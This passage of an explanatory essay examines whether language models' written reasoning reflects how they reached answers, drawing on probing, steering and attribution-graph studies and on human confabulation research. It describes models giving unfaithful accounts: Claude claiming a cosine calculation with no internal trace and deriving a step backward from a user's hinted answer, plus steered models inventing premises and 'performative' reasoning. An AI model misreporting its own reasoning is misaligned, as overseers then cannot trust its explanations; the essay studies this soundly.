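# Whether a Model's Stated Reasons Are Its Reasons When They Were Written After the Answer Was Fixed

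## The argument and the terms it depends on

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write out its reasoning before it answers a question. Readers tend to take that text as the reasons for the answer, as they would a colleague's explanation. Since about 2023, however, researchers have gathered evidence that on some questions the answer is already fixed inside the model before it writes any reasoning. Whether the written reasons are still the model's reasons in such cases depends partly on how the model works and partly on the much older question of what makes a reason anyone's own.

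Suppose someone asks a model whether the sentence "LeBron James shot a free throw" is plausible. The model writes that James is a basketball player, that free throws are part of basketball, and that the sentence is therefore plausible. The reasoning is sound, but a researcher who recorded the numbers inside the model at the end of the prompt, before it wrote any reasoning, could use a simple classifier to detect the answer "plausible" in them. This example is an illustration from *Post-hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, an early write-up of experiments on Google's Gemma 2 model. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) documented the effect in five small models, on most of the yes-or-no tasks they tried.

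### How a model writes, and how researchers look inside

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and special characters. Given a text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the reply is complete. Models generate all their text this way, including their reasoning.

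A model uses all the earlier text as input when it produces each new token, so written reasoning can influence the answer that follows. But the model also processes every token of the question before it writes anything, so an answer can form before the reasoning begins. That early answer can affect what the model writes later without passing through the written reasoning, because the network's attention layers carry information directly from one position in the text to later ones.

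A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its final answer. A self-explanation is what it writes later, when someone asks why it gave that answer. Because a self-explanation comes too late to change the answer, as a chain of thought can, it can only be an accurate or inaccurate report. A stated reason is any consideration the model gives in either kind of text to support its answer.

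A neural network turns input into output by arithmetic. In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe a network as layers of small units, each of which takes in a list of numbers, applies a mathematical function and passes the result on through connections of varying strength. Training adjusts those strengths until the outputs improve. The numbers the network computes while processing a particular text are its activations. Cappelen and Dever invent a mortgage applicant, Lucie, who wants to know which considerations led an AI system to give her a credit score of 550. The bank lets her watch the calculation. When she asks what one number in the middle of the network, 13,483, means, the bank replies that it means nothing by itself.

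Researchers can now do somewhat better than Lucie's bank. One of their tools is the probe, a simple classifier that they train to read a piece of information from activations. To build theirs, Cox and his co-authors recorded the activations at the colon that ended each prompt. They averaged the recordings for the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

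$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The result, $w$, is a direction in the space of possible activations. The probe predicts "yes" more strongly when a new question's activations at the colon point more closely along $w$. The usual score for such a probe is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case ranks above a randomly chosen "no" case. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. On most tasks, these probes scored above 0.9.

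A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Researchers can test this with activation steering. They add a chosen direction $w$ to the activations while the model is writing, replacing $x$ with $x + \alpha w$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the push, and check whether the output changes. The proper control is an equally large push in an unrelated direction, because any large enough push will disrupt a network.

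An attribution graph maps which internal features contributed to which others, and to the output, on one prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents such graphs for Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers made them by replacing part of the network with a stand-in built from features that mostly respond to recognisable concepts. When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas together with "capital" to Austin. The researchers then replaced the Texas features in the real model with California features, and the model wrote "Sacramento". This experiment was necessary because a graph describes the stand-in and gives only hypotheses about the original. The method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

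Much of this work is about faithfulness, the degree to which a model's text reflects the process that produced its answer. Faithfulness matters in practice because many people already rely on chains of thought as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that, among papers using chain of thought, 16 of 42 in medical AI and 17 of 27 in autonomous systems present it as a way to interpret a model. It argues that the written reasoning frequently diverges from the real decision process.

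### Late, idle and false

People usually call the suspicious cases post hoc reasoning, but the term has three meanings, and it helps to have a separate word for each. Cox and his co-authors use it to mean that the answer was determined before the chain of thought. The definition in the earlier write-up of the same project also required that the early answer causally influence the final one. In ordinary speech, calling an explanation post hoc usually means that it is made up.

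Reasoning text is late when the answer could be read from the model's internal state before the text was written. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that in models trained to reason at length, a probe could sometimes predict whether the model would call an external tool before the model had produced any reasoning. Not all reasoning is late. *Why2Speak* (2026) followed one model's decision through its chain of thought and found that probes did no better than the text alone for the first three quarters (AUC 0.64 to 0.68), then reached 0.976 at the end.

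Text is idle when changing or removing it would not change the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models often reach a point, well before they stop writing, after which further steps do not change the probability of the final answer. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55 per cent with almost no loss in performance.

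A stated reason is false when the consideration it cites made no difference to the answer, even if it would have justified the answer. When Claude adds 36 and 59 and is asked how, it describes the school method of carrying the one. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) instead describes two paths inside the model, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. The school method would also give 95, but Claude didn't use it to get this answer.

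"Late" and "idle" describe a piece of text, while "false" describes what the text cites, which is one reason the three are confused with one another. None of them entails another, as a case of each on its own will show.

One question in the Cox experiments describes a man called Ralph talking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima, and asks whether the sentence contains an anachronism. A model might reply that the battle took place in 1945, long before there were iPhones. On this task, probes could read the answer almost perfectly before the model wrote its reasoning, so the reasoning is late. But a model's reasoning can still affect its answers. When Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with a doctored version that supported the opposite answer, between 52 and 78 per cent of the answers changed, depending on the model. The stated reason may also be true, because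 the gap between the dates may have produced the early answer even though the model wrote about it afterwards.

A stated reason can be idle without being late. A model solving a puzzle about the order of three books on a shelf might begin by copying out a clue, that the blue book is to the right of the orange one, before its answer is fixed. Deleting the copy would not change the answer, since the clue is still in the question. The copied line still gives a true reason for the answer, because changing the clue in the question would change the answer.

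A stated reason can also be false without being late or idle. When a task includes the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claims to have run a calculation of which Anthropic could find no trace. The missing trace is good evidence that there was no calculation, but not proof, because Anthropic's tools capture only a fraction of what the model computes. Suppose that the model first produced the figure as it wrote it down, and that the final answer depends on that figure. Then the text came before the answer was fixed and helped determine it, but the text is still false because the calculation it cites never happened.

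If "post hoc reasoning" means only text written after the answer was fixed, the term leaves open whether the text has any effect and whether its reasons are false. "Confabulation" is used in two senses. Psychologists and philosophers use it for a sincere but ungrounded account of one's own reasons or past. In some machine-learning papers, including the one by Cox and his co-authors, it means inventing false premises to support an answer. Such premises make the text wrong about its subject, such as basketball or history, but not necessarily wrong in what it implies about the model.

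### Three kinds of reason

"Reason" is also ambiguous. A woman leaves a party at ten, and when the host asks why, she mentions her early train. The early train is her reason for leaving, the consideration she acts on. Philosophers call this a motivating or agential reason, though "agent's reason" is plainer. A storm is also on its way. It counts in favour of leaving, so it is a normative reason for her to go, but she hasn't heard about it, so it is not her reason. She also missed a train last month and has been nervous about trains ever since. Missing that train is a reason why she left, because it helps to explain her leaving and why the early train mattered so much to her, even if it never crossed her mind.

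One fact can fill more than one of these roles. The early train both favours leaving and moves her to leave. If the railway has cancelled it without her knowledge, she still takes the train into account, but it no longer favours leaving, since most philosophers hold that only facts can be normative reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) treats the distinction between normative and motivating reasons as generally accepted, and adds that some reasons explain an action without favouring it or having motivated the agent.

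Reasons why include many subpersonal processes, which take place in the parts of an agent and which we can describe without attributing any thought or reason to the whole agent. For example, the wine may have made her drowsy. Activations, and the directions researchers find in them using probes, are also subpersonal.

The encyclopedia's examples are actions, but most experiments on language models concern answers to questions, which are more like beliefs than actions. The same distinctions apply to beliefs. For example, someone may have excellent evidence for a belief and yet hold it out of wishful thinking. Philosophers use the term "basing relation" for the connection between a belief and the reasons for which a person actually holds it, as opposed to reasons the person merely has.

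In the Iwo Jima case, the fact that the battle took place in 1945 is a normative reason for the answer, and it would still be one if the model had chosen its answer by tossing a coin. The direction that the probe found, and whatever in the training data put it there, are reasons why the model answered as it did. Neither point settles whether the date was the model's own reason, an agent's reason, as the early train was the woman's.

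### The undermining argument

The case for saying that it was not can be set out in four steps.

1. The answer was fixed before the model wrote the stated reasons.
2. So the stated reasons did not help to produce it.
3. A reason is an agent's own only if it helped to produce what it explains.
4. So the stated reasons are not the model's.

Steps 2 and 3 together do entail 4. The trouble, if there is any, lies earlier or in 3 itself.

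A probe alone doesn't establish step 1, because an answer can be readable without being fixed. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) give one reason for caution in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. Activations carry information about whatever name the model is about to write, and a probe that picks up this information may appear to have found a decision. Step 1 also doesn't entail step 2 by itself, because it means only that the text was written after the answer was fixed. Step 2 requires that the text had no effect on the answer. If "stated reasons" means the considerations as well as the sentences expressing them, step 2 also requires that those considerations made no difference. The woman at the party explains why she is leaving after she has put on her coat, but nobody infers from the timing that the train had nothing to do with her decision.

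Step 3 is a philosophical claim, and no experiment on activations will establish or refute it. It has respectable precedents, the best known being Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes".

Philosophers have defended four positions that bear on this argument, mostly with human beings in mind. The first, which follows Davidson, accepts 3, and so accepts the conclusion wherever 1 and 2 are true. The second holds that a mechanism and a reason do not compete, and so rejects the step from 1 to 2. Sandis defends this view in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons* for people who report their considerations correctly without knowing why these weighed with them. The third rejects 3 on the ground that a reason can become one's own when one upholds it and answers for it. This draws on what Richard Moran, as summarised in *Authoring choices and constructing the self*, calls authorship.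 The fourth denies that there is any agent for 4 to be about. On this view, the stated reasons are not the model's because a model, like a keyboard, cannot have reasons.

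## What interpretability experiments have found

Most of the evidence that models settle on an answer before writing their reasoning concerns easy questions, and much of it comes from small models. Some researchers read the answer from a model's activations before the model has written anything. Others remove or replace the reasoning and check whether the answer changes, or push the activations towards a different answer. On easy questions, these methods mostly give the same result: the answer is present early. On harder questions, the answer often forms while the model writes, and the reasoning text helps determine it.

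### Reading the answer in advance

Cox and colleagues tested two of Google's Gemma 2 models and three of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. None had the extra training that teaches reasoning models to write long chains of thought before answering. The models answered yes-or-no questions from four tasks: whether a sentence contains something out of its time (Anachronisms), whether a sentence about sport is plausible (Sports Understanding), whether an action is appropriate (Social Chemistry), and whether a conclusion follows from clues about an ordering (Logical Deduction). Each task had 500 questions for building the probe and 500 for testing it. The researchers randomized the order of the two options, so a probe could not succeed by detecting a preference for the letter A.

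The probe direction $w$ is again $\mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$. The researchers scored each new question by the cosine of the angle between $w$ and the question's activations $x$ at the end of the prompt:

$$s = \cos(x, w) = \frac{x \cdot w}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert}$$

A probe this simple has little capacity to solve the questions itself, so its success is good evidence that the model's activations already encoded the answer.

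The table lists the probe scores with three other results from the same experiments. The ranges cover the five models, and the accuracy gain is averaged over the models.

| Task | Probe AUC | Gain in accuracy from reasoning | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | 1 point | 2 to 14% | 52 to 78% |
| Social Chemistry | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0 points | 0 to 2% | 10 to 38% |
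| Sports Understanding | 0.81 to 0.96 | 9 points | 10 to 52% | 16 to 54% |
| Logical Deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | 10 points | 0 to 20% | 18 to 40% |

Cox and colleagues propose that probe scores are low on Logical Deduction because the models work out these answers while they write. This fits the averages only loosely, since reasoning helped almost as much on Sports Understanding, where the probes did far better. On Logical Deduction, the larger Gemma gained most from reasoning (from 65 to 90 per cent correct), yet it was also the model whose answers the probe predicted best. A low score may mean either that the answer does not exist yet or that it exists in a form that a single direction does not capture.

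Reasoning models show early signals too, at least for simple choices. Esakkiraja and colleagues tested tool calls, such as a request to a weather service, in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They used two benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), When2Call and BFCL, which mix requests that suit an available tool with requests that don't. Their probe calculated a probability from a weighted sum of the model's activations, using learned weights. Just before the first reasoning token, its AUC was above 0.90 for all four pairings of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 for three.

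About 5 per cent of the way into the reasoning, the probes predicted the final action less well than they had before the reasoning began, and they became almost perfect only at the end. Their predictions before the reasoning matched those at the end more than 80 per cent of the time. In a supplementary test on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they matched less often.

Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip reflects uncertainty introduced by the reasoning itself. Part of it may be an artefact, because recordings made before the reasoning starts all come from the same place in the prompt, whereas the token 5 per cent of the way through the reasoning could be anything. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Theater* that probes reading one token at a time did little better than chance across a long chain of thought. Attention probes, which learn to weigh and combine activations from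 all the tokens so far, succeeded. A probe's failure at one point in the text therefore doesn't show that the answer is missing from the model's activations.

### Removing and replacing the reasoning

To test whether the models' answers depended on their reasoning, Cox and colleagues took 50 correctly answered questions for each pairing of model and task and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 pairings, at most 20 per cent of the answers changed, whereas a model that was guessing would have changed about half. Both exceptions were on Sports Understanding, where the larger Gemma changed 52 per cent of its answers and the smallest Qwen 32 per cent. With only 50 questions per pairing, a single answer moves these figures by two percentage points, but the overall pattern is clear.

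On Anachronisms, reasoning doctored by GPT-5 overturned most answers in every model. GPT-5 made small edits, such as adding a negation, so that the text implied the opposite answer without stating it. On the same task, the probes were nearly perfect and reasoning added almost nothing to accuracy. The models could therefore do without the reasoning, but they often followed it when it was wrong. Cox and colleagues conclude that the answer forms early and is held "defeasibly", meaning that later text can overturn it.

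A finer version of the removal test cuts the reasoning at many points. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, stopped reasoning models after each sentence of their chains of thought and made them answer at once. They did this by inserting the marker that ends the reasoning, followed by the opening words of an answer. If $A_0$ is the answer with no reasoning and $A_i$ the answer after sentence $i$, the last change of answer comes at

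$$t^{*} = \max\{\, i : A_i \neq A_{i+1} \,\}$$

Forced answers often switch to an alternative and back within a few sentences, so Datta and colleagues counted a change only after the new answer had lasted for several sentences in a row.

On Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in 32 per cent of cases, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. The 32 per cent figure depends on the mix of tasks, because results varied widely between them. With brief flickers in the answer smoothed out, it stayed the same throughout in 99 per cent of tool choices, 67 per cent of multiple-choice questions, 63 per cent of search queries and only 24 per cent of mathematics questions with numerical answers.

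The 760 tokens after the last change may include checks that happened to confirm the answer. Those checks changed nothing on that occasion, but they could have caught an error. The last change also can't be identified until the reasoning is over, so to save tokens in practice, Datta and colleagues had to train a probe to guess when the answer had settled. The probe saved about 500 tokens per question and reduced accuracy by less than 2 points.

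A model's answer can stay the same throughout its reasoning and still be wrong. Datta and colleagues also used Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions on which accuracy was only 5 per cent. Ignoring brief changes, the answer stayed the same from start to finish on 49 per cent of the questions. On more than 40 per cent of the questions, therefore, the first answer was wrong and remained unchanged through hundreds of tokens of reasoning.

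### Pushing the model towards another answer

The removal tests show that a model can give the same answer without its reasoning, but they don't identify what inside the model produces that answer. Cox and colleagues used activation steering to look for the cause. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and added the probe direction to its activations, at increasing strengths, to push it towards the wrong answer. As a control, they used random directions of the same length at right angles to the probe direction.

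Pushing along the probe direction changed more answers than pushing in a random direction for every model and task. Random pushes also changed many answers, levelling off at about half, as one would expect if the model were guessing between two options. The gap was widest in the two largest models because random pushes changed fewer answers there, not because the probe direction was much more effective. At high strengths, the models began to produce text from which the researchers could not extract an answer.

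The steered models' reasoning included two notable patterns. In the first, the model states a false premise that supports the new answer. Asked whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible, a steered model wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and answered yes. In the second, the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow from them. Told that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, a steered model repeated this correctly but then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

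Cox and colleagues argue that the push had not simply broken the model, because inventing a suitable premise takes intact reasoning ability. They also argue that where the reasoning stays correct but the answer changes, the push cannot have acted through the reasoning. But a third kind of output weakens both points. Some texts had false premises and a conclusion that did not follow from them, and these became more common as the push grew stronger. GPT-5-mini sorted the texts. In a random sample of 200 of its verdicts, it placed 108 texts in this incoherent group, 47 in the group with invented premises that supported the conclusion, and 40 in the group with true premises and a conclusion that did not follow. When it sorted the same 200 again, it gave the same label 81.5 per cent of the time.

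Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the decision to call a tool in both directions. They used 100 new examples for each test. At the strongest pushes, the following shares of decisions changed:

| Model | Benchmark | From tool call to none | From none to tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

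A direction taken from an unrelated task, distinguishing true statements from false ones, changed no decisions, so the effect seems specific to tool calls. Steering changed GLM-Z1-9B's decisions much more often on BFCL than on When2Call, so a direction that predicts a choice very well may still have little effect on it.

In one example, a user says "play baby Shark" to Qwen3-4B, and the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the probe's estimate of the probability of a tool call is 0.16 before the model starts reasoning. The model then reasons that it can't play music and tells the user so. With steering, it again notes that the tool only adjusts the volume, but it assumes this must be the function the user wants and sets the volume to 100.

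To see how common such reasoning was, the researchers had two other language models compare the steered and unsteered texts and sort the differences into six categories. When Qwen3-4B switched to calling a tool on When2Call, the two judges agreed on a category in 58 cases. In 53 of these, they found invented support, such as facts or user intentions absent from the request. In the other five, the text acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it. Steering the same model away from a tool call more often produced long hesitation. Asked for a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, it questioned whether the city's name needed a state after it, wrote nearly three times as much as it had without steering, and then asked the user for more details.

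### Tracing a calculation back to a hint

Steering experiments show that a model can invent premises, but not how often it does so without steering. Attribution graphs let researchers examine ordinary output more closely, one prompt at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues compared three mathematics problems that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered with similar-looking steps.

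One problem required the square root of 0.64. Claude wrote 0.8, and the graph showed features that computed the square root, so the written steps matched steps inside the network. The second problem required the cosine of a large number. Claude claimed to have calculated it, but Anthropic found no trace of that calculation, and the graph suggested that Claude had guessed.

The third problem included a hint. Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied it by 5, and got 4. According to the graph, Claude derived the 0.8 from the user's 4 and the 5 it was about to multiply by, in effect dividing 4 by 5 to find a cosine that would lead to the user's answer.

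In the hinted cosine problem, the answer shaped a step that was written as if it led to the answer. A reader could not tell this from the text, because the written steps look as good as those for the square root. On the Anachronisms questions, by contrast, the reasoning may only repeat the basis for an answer the model had already reached.

Three prompts are very little evidence about language models in general. Lindsey and colleagues chose them to illustrate three mechanisms and did not measure how often each occurs. The finding about the hint is better supported than the finding that a calculation was missing, because it rests on a path the researchers found rather than on their failure to find one.

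### Harder questions and larger models

Boppana and colleagues studied the largest models in this research, DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B, with about 120 billion. They compared two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which usually take several steps to solve.

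Boppana and colleagues estimated the model's final answer at each point in its reasoning. They used an attention probe to predict it from the activations, cut the reasoning short and forced the model to answer, and had a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and judge whether it indicated an answer. They call the reasoning performative if the probe can predict the answer well before the text reader can, because the model is then writing as though it were still undecided. To measure this, they compared how quickly the probe and the text reader became more accurate as the reasoning went on. The difference between the two rates is near zero when the text reveals the answer at about the same pace as the activations.

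For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions in MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond. On the recall questions, the probe was accurate from the start and improved little, while the text reader started out much less accurate but caught up quickly. On the science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. The contrast was less clear for GPT-OSS-120B, with differences of 0.435 on recall and 0.227 on science, so some of its reasoning on hard questions also lagged behind its internal state.

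Two of DeepSeek-R1's answers illustrate the contrast. One question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe assigned one option more than 90 per cent confidence as soon as the prompt ended. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times while the probe's reading stayed the same. Another question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The model first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 it identified the difference between the two versions, and the text and the probe changed to a new answer at about the same time.

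Boppana and colleagues found that phrases such as "wait" and "aha" carry some information about what is happening inside the model. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or reported a realisation about 20 times per thousand steps when the probe was highly confident throughout, and 45 times per thousand otherwise. The timing was much less consistent. On the recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 tended to reconsider in its text after the internal change, while GPT-OSS-120B tended to do so before it, as would be expected if writing the words helped to change the answer. These patterns shifted when the researchers changed the size of the search window, so the evidence for either order is weak.

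Difficulty also depends on the model. On the same recall questions, probes could read DeepSeek-R1's answer early in the reasoning, but could barely read the answer of a 1.5-billion-parameter version at the start and could read it clearly only in the second half. A larger model stores more facts, so it can answer more questions without working anything out. As models grow, they should therefore write their reasoning after the answer is fixed on more questions, and need reasoning to reach an answer only on harder ones.

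Other experiments support the same division. When Datta and colleagues removed all the reasoning from Qwen3-4B, its accuracy fell by about 15 points on multiple-choice questions and 60 points on mathematics. Cox and colleagues repeated their probe experiment on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, and found much lower scores than in the five smaller models on every task except Anachronisms. They suggest that in reasoning models, most of the computation that determines the answer happens during the chain of thought.

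Results on hard questions vary, however. On GPQA-Diamond, Boppana and colleagues found that text and internal state advanced together in DeepSeek-R1. On the same benchmark, after smoothing out brief fluctuations, Datta and colleagues found that 44 per cent of forced answers never changed and that 60 per cent of the tokens came after the last change. The two studies used different models and measures, and an average can improve steadily even when nothing changes on many individual questions. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compares the step at which a model seems to settle internally with the step at which its text reaches the answer. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, it reports that the two were aligned on 61.9 per cent of steps.

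Theory also gives a reason to expect that some answers cannot come early. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model of a language model, in which only a limited amount of information can flow from one part of the text to another. It proves that for three kinds of problem the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to the input length $n$, written $\Omega(n)$. Two of these problems are deciding which of two symbols is more common in a list and deciding whether a route connects two points in a network. The proof applies to the simplified model, but leading reasoning models behaved as it predicts. The number of tokens they used on these problems grew roughly in proportion to input length, and they failed when limited to fewer.

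A model may need to write tokens before answering without needing their content. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, explains that every extra token gives the network another pass through all its layers, and that the model can use the text as an external memory for intermediate results. The benefit of extra passes doesn't depend on the words, and the survey describes experiments in which models solved complex problems after writing nothing but dots. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) points out that models need close supervision in training before they can use such filler. Even so, the 60-point fall in the mathematics result shows only that Qwen3-4B needed to write something before answering, not how much of the benefit came from the content.

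Replacing the content of the reasoning is a better test, and the results are mixed. Misleading reasoning changed many answers in the experiments by Cox and colleagues. But Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes work from Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University, where replacing a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text did not harm its performance on a formal reasoning task. The same article reports a study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which between 30 and 60 per cent of the steps that open reasoning models wrote on mathematics questions had minimal effect on the answer.

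All the probing and steering studies here used models whose internals are open to outside researchers. The researchers who spoke to Quanta Magazine accepted that negative findings, especially from small open models, may not apply to the latest commercial systems. Outsiders can do little to check, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their reasoning models' raw chains of thought.

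### A leaning is not yet a commitment

A probe may predict a model's answer without detecting a decision. Cox and colleagues doubt that their probes found anything as specific as "my answer is yes". When they checked which words the probe directions would make a model more likely to write, they tended to find general concepts that bear on the answer, such as "impossible" for Anachronisms. On this interpretation, the model represents an iPhone at Iwo Jima as out of place, and an observer who knows the question can infer the model's likely answer from that.

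The probes at least predict the model's own answers and not just the correct ones. The smallest Qwen model answered only 67 per cent of the Anachronisms questions correctly when it reasoned, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988. A probe that detected only whether a sentence contained an anachronism could not have done so well, because it would have predicted the wrong answer for most of the questions the model got wrong.

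The evidence is less clear for tool calls. A probe that predicts whether the model will call a tool may only be detecting whether a suitable tool is available for the request. If the model usually acts correctly, that would be enough to predict its action in most cases. Testing the probe only on the model's errors would help rule this out, because in those cases the model's action differs from the correct one.

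Even a leaning that belongs to the model may not be fixed. On Anachronisms, where misleading reasoning overturned most answers, the probe had predicted the answer the model would reach if nothing intervened. A model is committed to an answer only if that answer survives different continuations of the text, which a probe reading taken at one moment doesn't measure.

### When the steering happened

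Both steering studies kept steering while the model wrote, so they may not get past this difficulty, even though steering changes the activations instead of only reading them. Cox and colleagues took their direction from the model's state before the reasoning, then added it at every token after the prompt, including the tokens of the final answer. Esakkiraja and colleagues added theirs both while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote.

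The push could therefore have changed the answer in at least three ways. It may have altered an early decision that determined everything after it. It may have altered the reasoning as the model wrote it, which then led to a new answer. Or it may have acted directly on the choice of the final word. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that their cases of true premises followed by the wrong conclusion are compatible with this last possibility. If that is what happened, those cases would not be evidence about a decision made before the reasoning.

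A result from Esakkiraja and colleagues fits the idea that the effect builds up as the model writes. Qwen3-4B can answer with its reasoning switched on or off, and on When2Call the strongest push towards a tool call changed 62 per cent of decisions with reasoning on and 29 per cent with it off. If the push worked only by altering a decision the model had already made, the reasoning should have made little difference. With reasoning on, the push can be applied at hundreds more tokens and can act through more text.

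On Anachronisms, Cox and colleagues could predict GPT-OSS-20B's answer in advance from a direction in its activations, with an AUC above 0.9. Yet steering the model along that direction changed barely more answers than steering it in a random direction. They speculate that reasoning models depend less on the early signal and more on the text they write. The steering method may also be poorly suited to this model.

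A cleaner experiment would apply the push only while the model read the prompt and stop once it began to write. If the answer still changed, the model's state while reading the prompt would have caused the change, though perhaps through the reasoning. Cox and colleagues instead propose stopping the push just before the final answer. This would rule out a direct effect on the answer's wording, but the push would still affect the reasoning as the model wrote it.

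## Human studies of mistaken reasons, and how far the comparison holds

When steering led Qwen3-4B to turn up the volume for a user who had asked for a song, the model's reasoning cited a wish that fit this action. Psychologists have produced similar behaviour in people since the 1970s. In their experiments, something a person overlooks or thinks irrelevant affects a choice, and the person sincerely gives a different explanation for it. The undermining argument about models parallels the psychologists' conclusions, so its strength depends partly on how well those conclusions have held up.

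### The experiments

The best-known case comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Under the guise of a consumer survey, the researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When asked whether position could have had any effect, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. The researchers found the effect by accident, while trying and failing to influence people's choices through the smell of the garments.

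In one experiment they set up, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to prompt a particular answer later. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they almost never gave them as an explanation. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

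People also credited influences that had no effect. Another 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, yet 86 per cent of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted nearly the same effect.

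Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own responses by judging what would be a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would, rather than by observing the process that produced them. These explanations are correct when the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

*The Integrated Mind* (1978), by Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux, describes a patient whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain to treat severe epilepsy. Each half of the brain receives information from the opposite side of the visual field, and in most people the left half controls speech. The researchers showed a chicken's claw to the left half of the patient's brain and a snowy scene to the right half, then asked him to pick related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. The half of his brain that controlled speech had not seen the snow, and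 when the researchers asked why he had chosen those pictures, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

People with intact brains will explain choices they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues described a study of what they called choice blindness in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

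The participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13 per cent. Including swaps they identified in later interviews, they noticed no more than 26 per cent. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would have spotted such a trick. Some of the reasons participants gave cited a feature that only the substituted face had, so they could not have been reasons for the original choice. Other reasons fitted only the original face, as when someone praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between explanations of real and swapped choices.

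In moral dumbfounding, people keep a moral judgment after they run out of reasons for it. In *Moral Dumbfounding* (2000), Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy gave students a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, using contraception. The pair keep it secret and come to no harm. Most students condemned the act and mentioned dangers such as birth defects or emotional damage. When an interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out, many students gave up their reasons one after another but still said the act was wrong, though they could not explain why.

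### What the critics leave standing

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged some weaknesses in their studies. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be mistaken, although their own predictions about which influences would matter were no better than their subjects' reports. A word pair or a position may have been only one of several causes, so people who named something else may have named a more important one. Some shoppers may have denied that position affected them only to avoid looking foolish.

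Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on perception of cognitive processes*, objected to Nisbett and Wilson's statistical tests, their definition of a cause and the form of their theory, which Smith and Miller thought no evidence could refute. According to Nisbett and Wilson, even a correct report comes from a theory about causes that happens to be right, so accurate reports can't count against their view.

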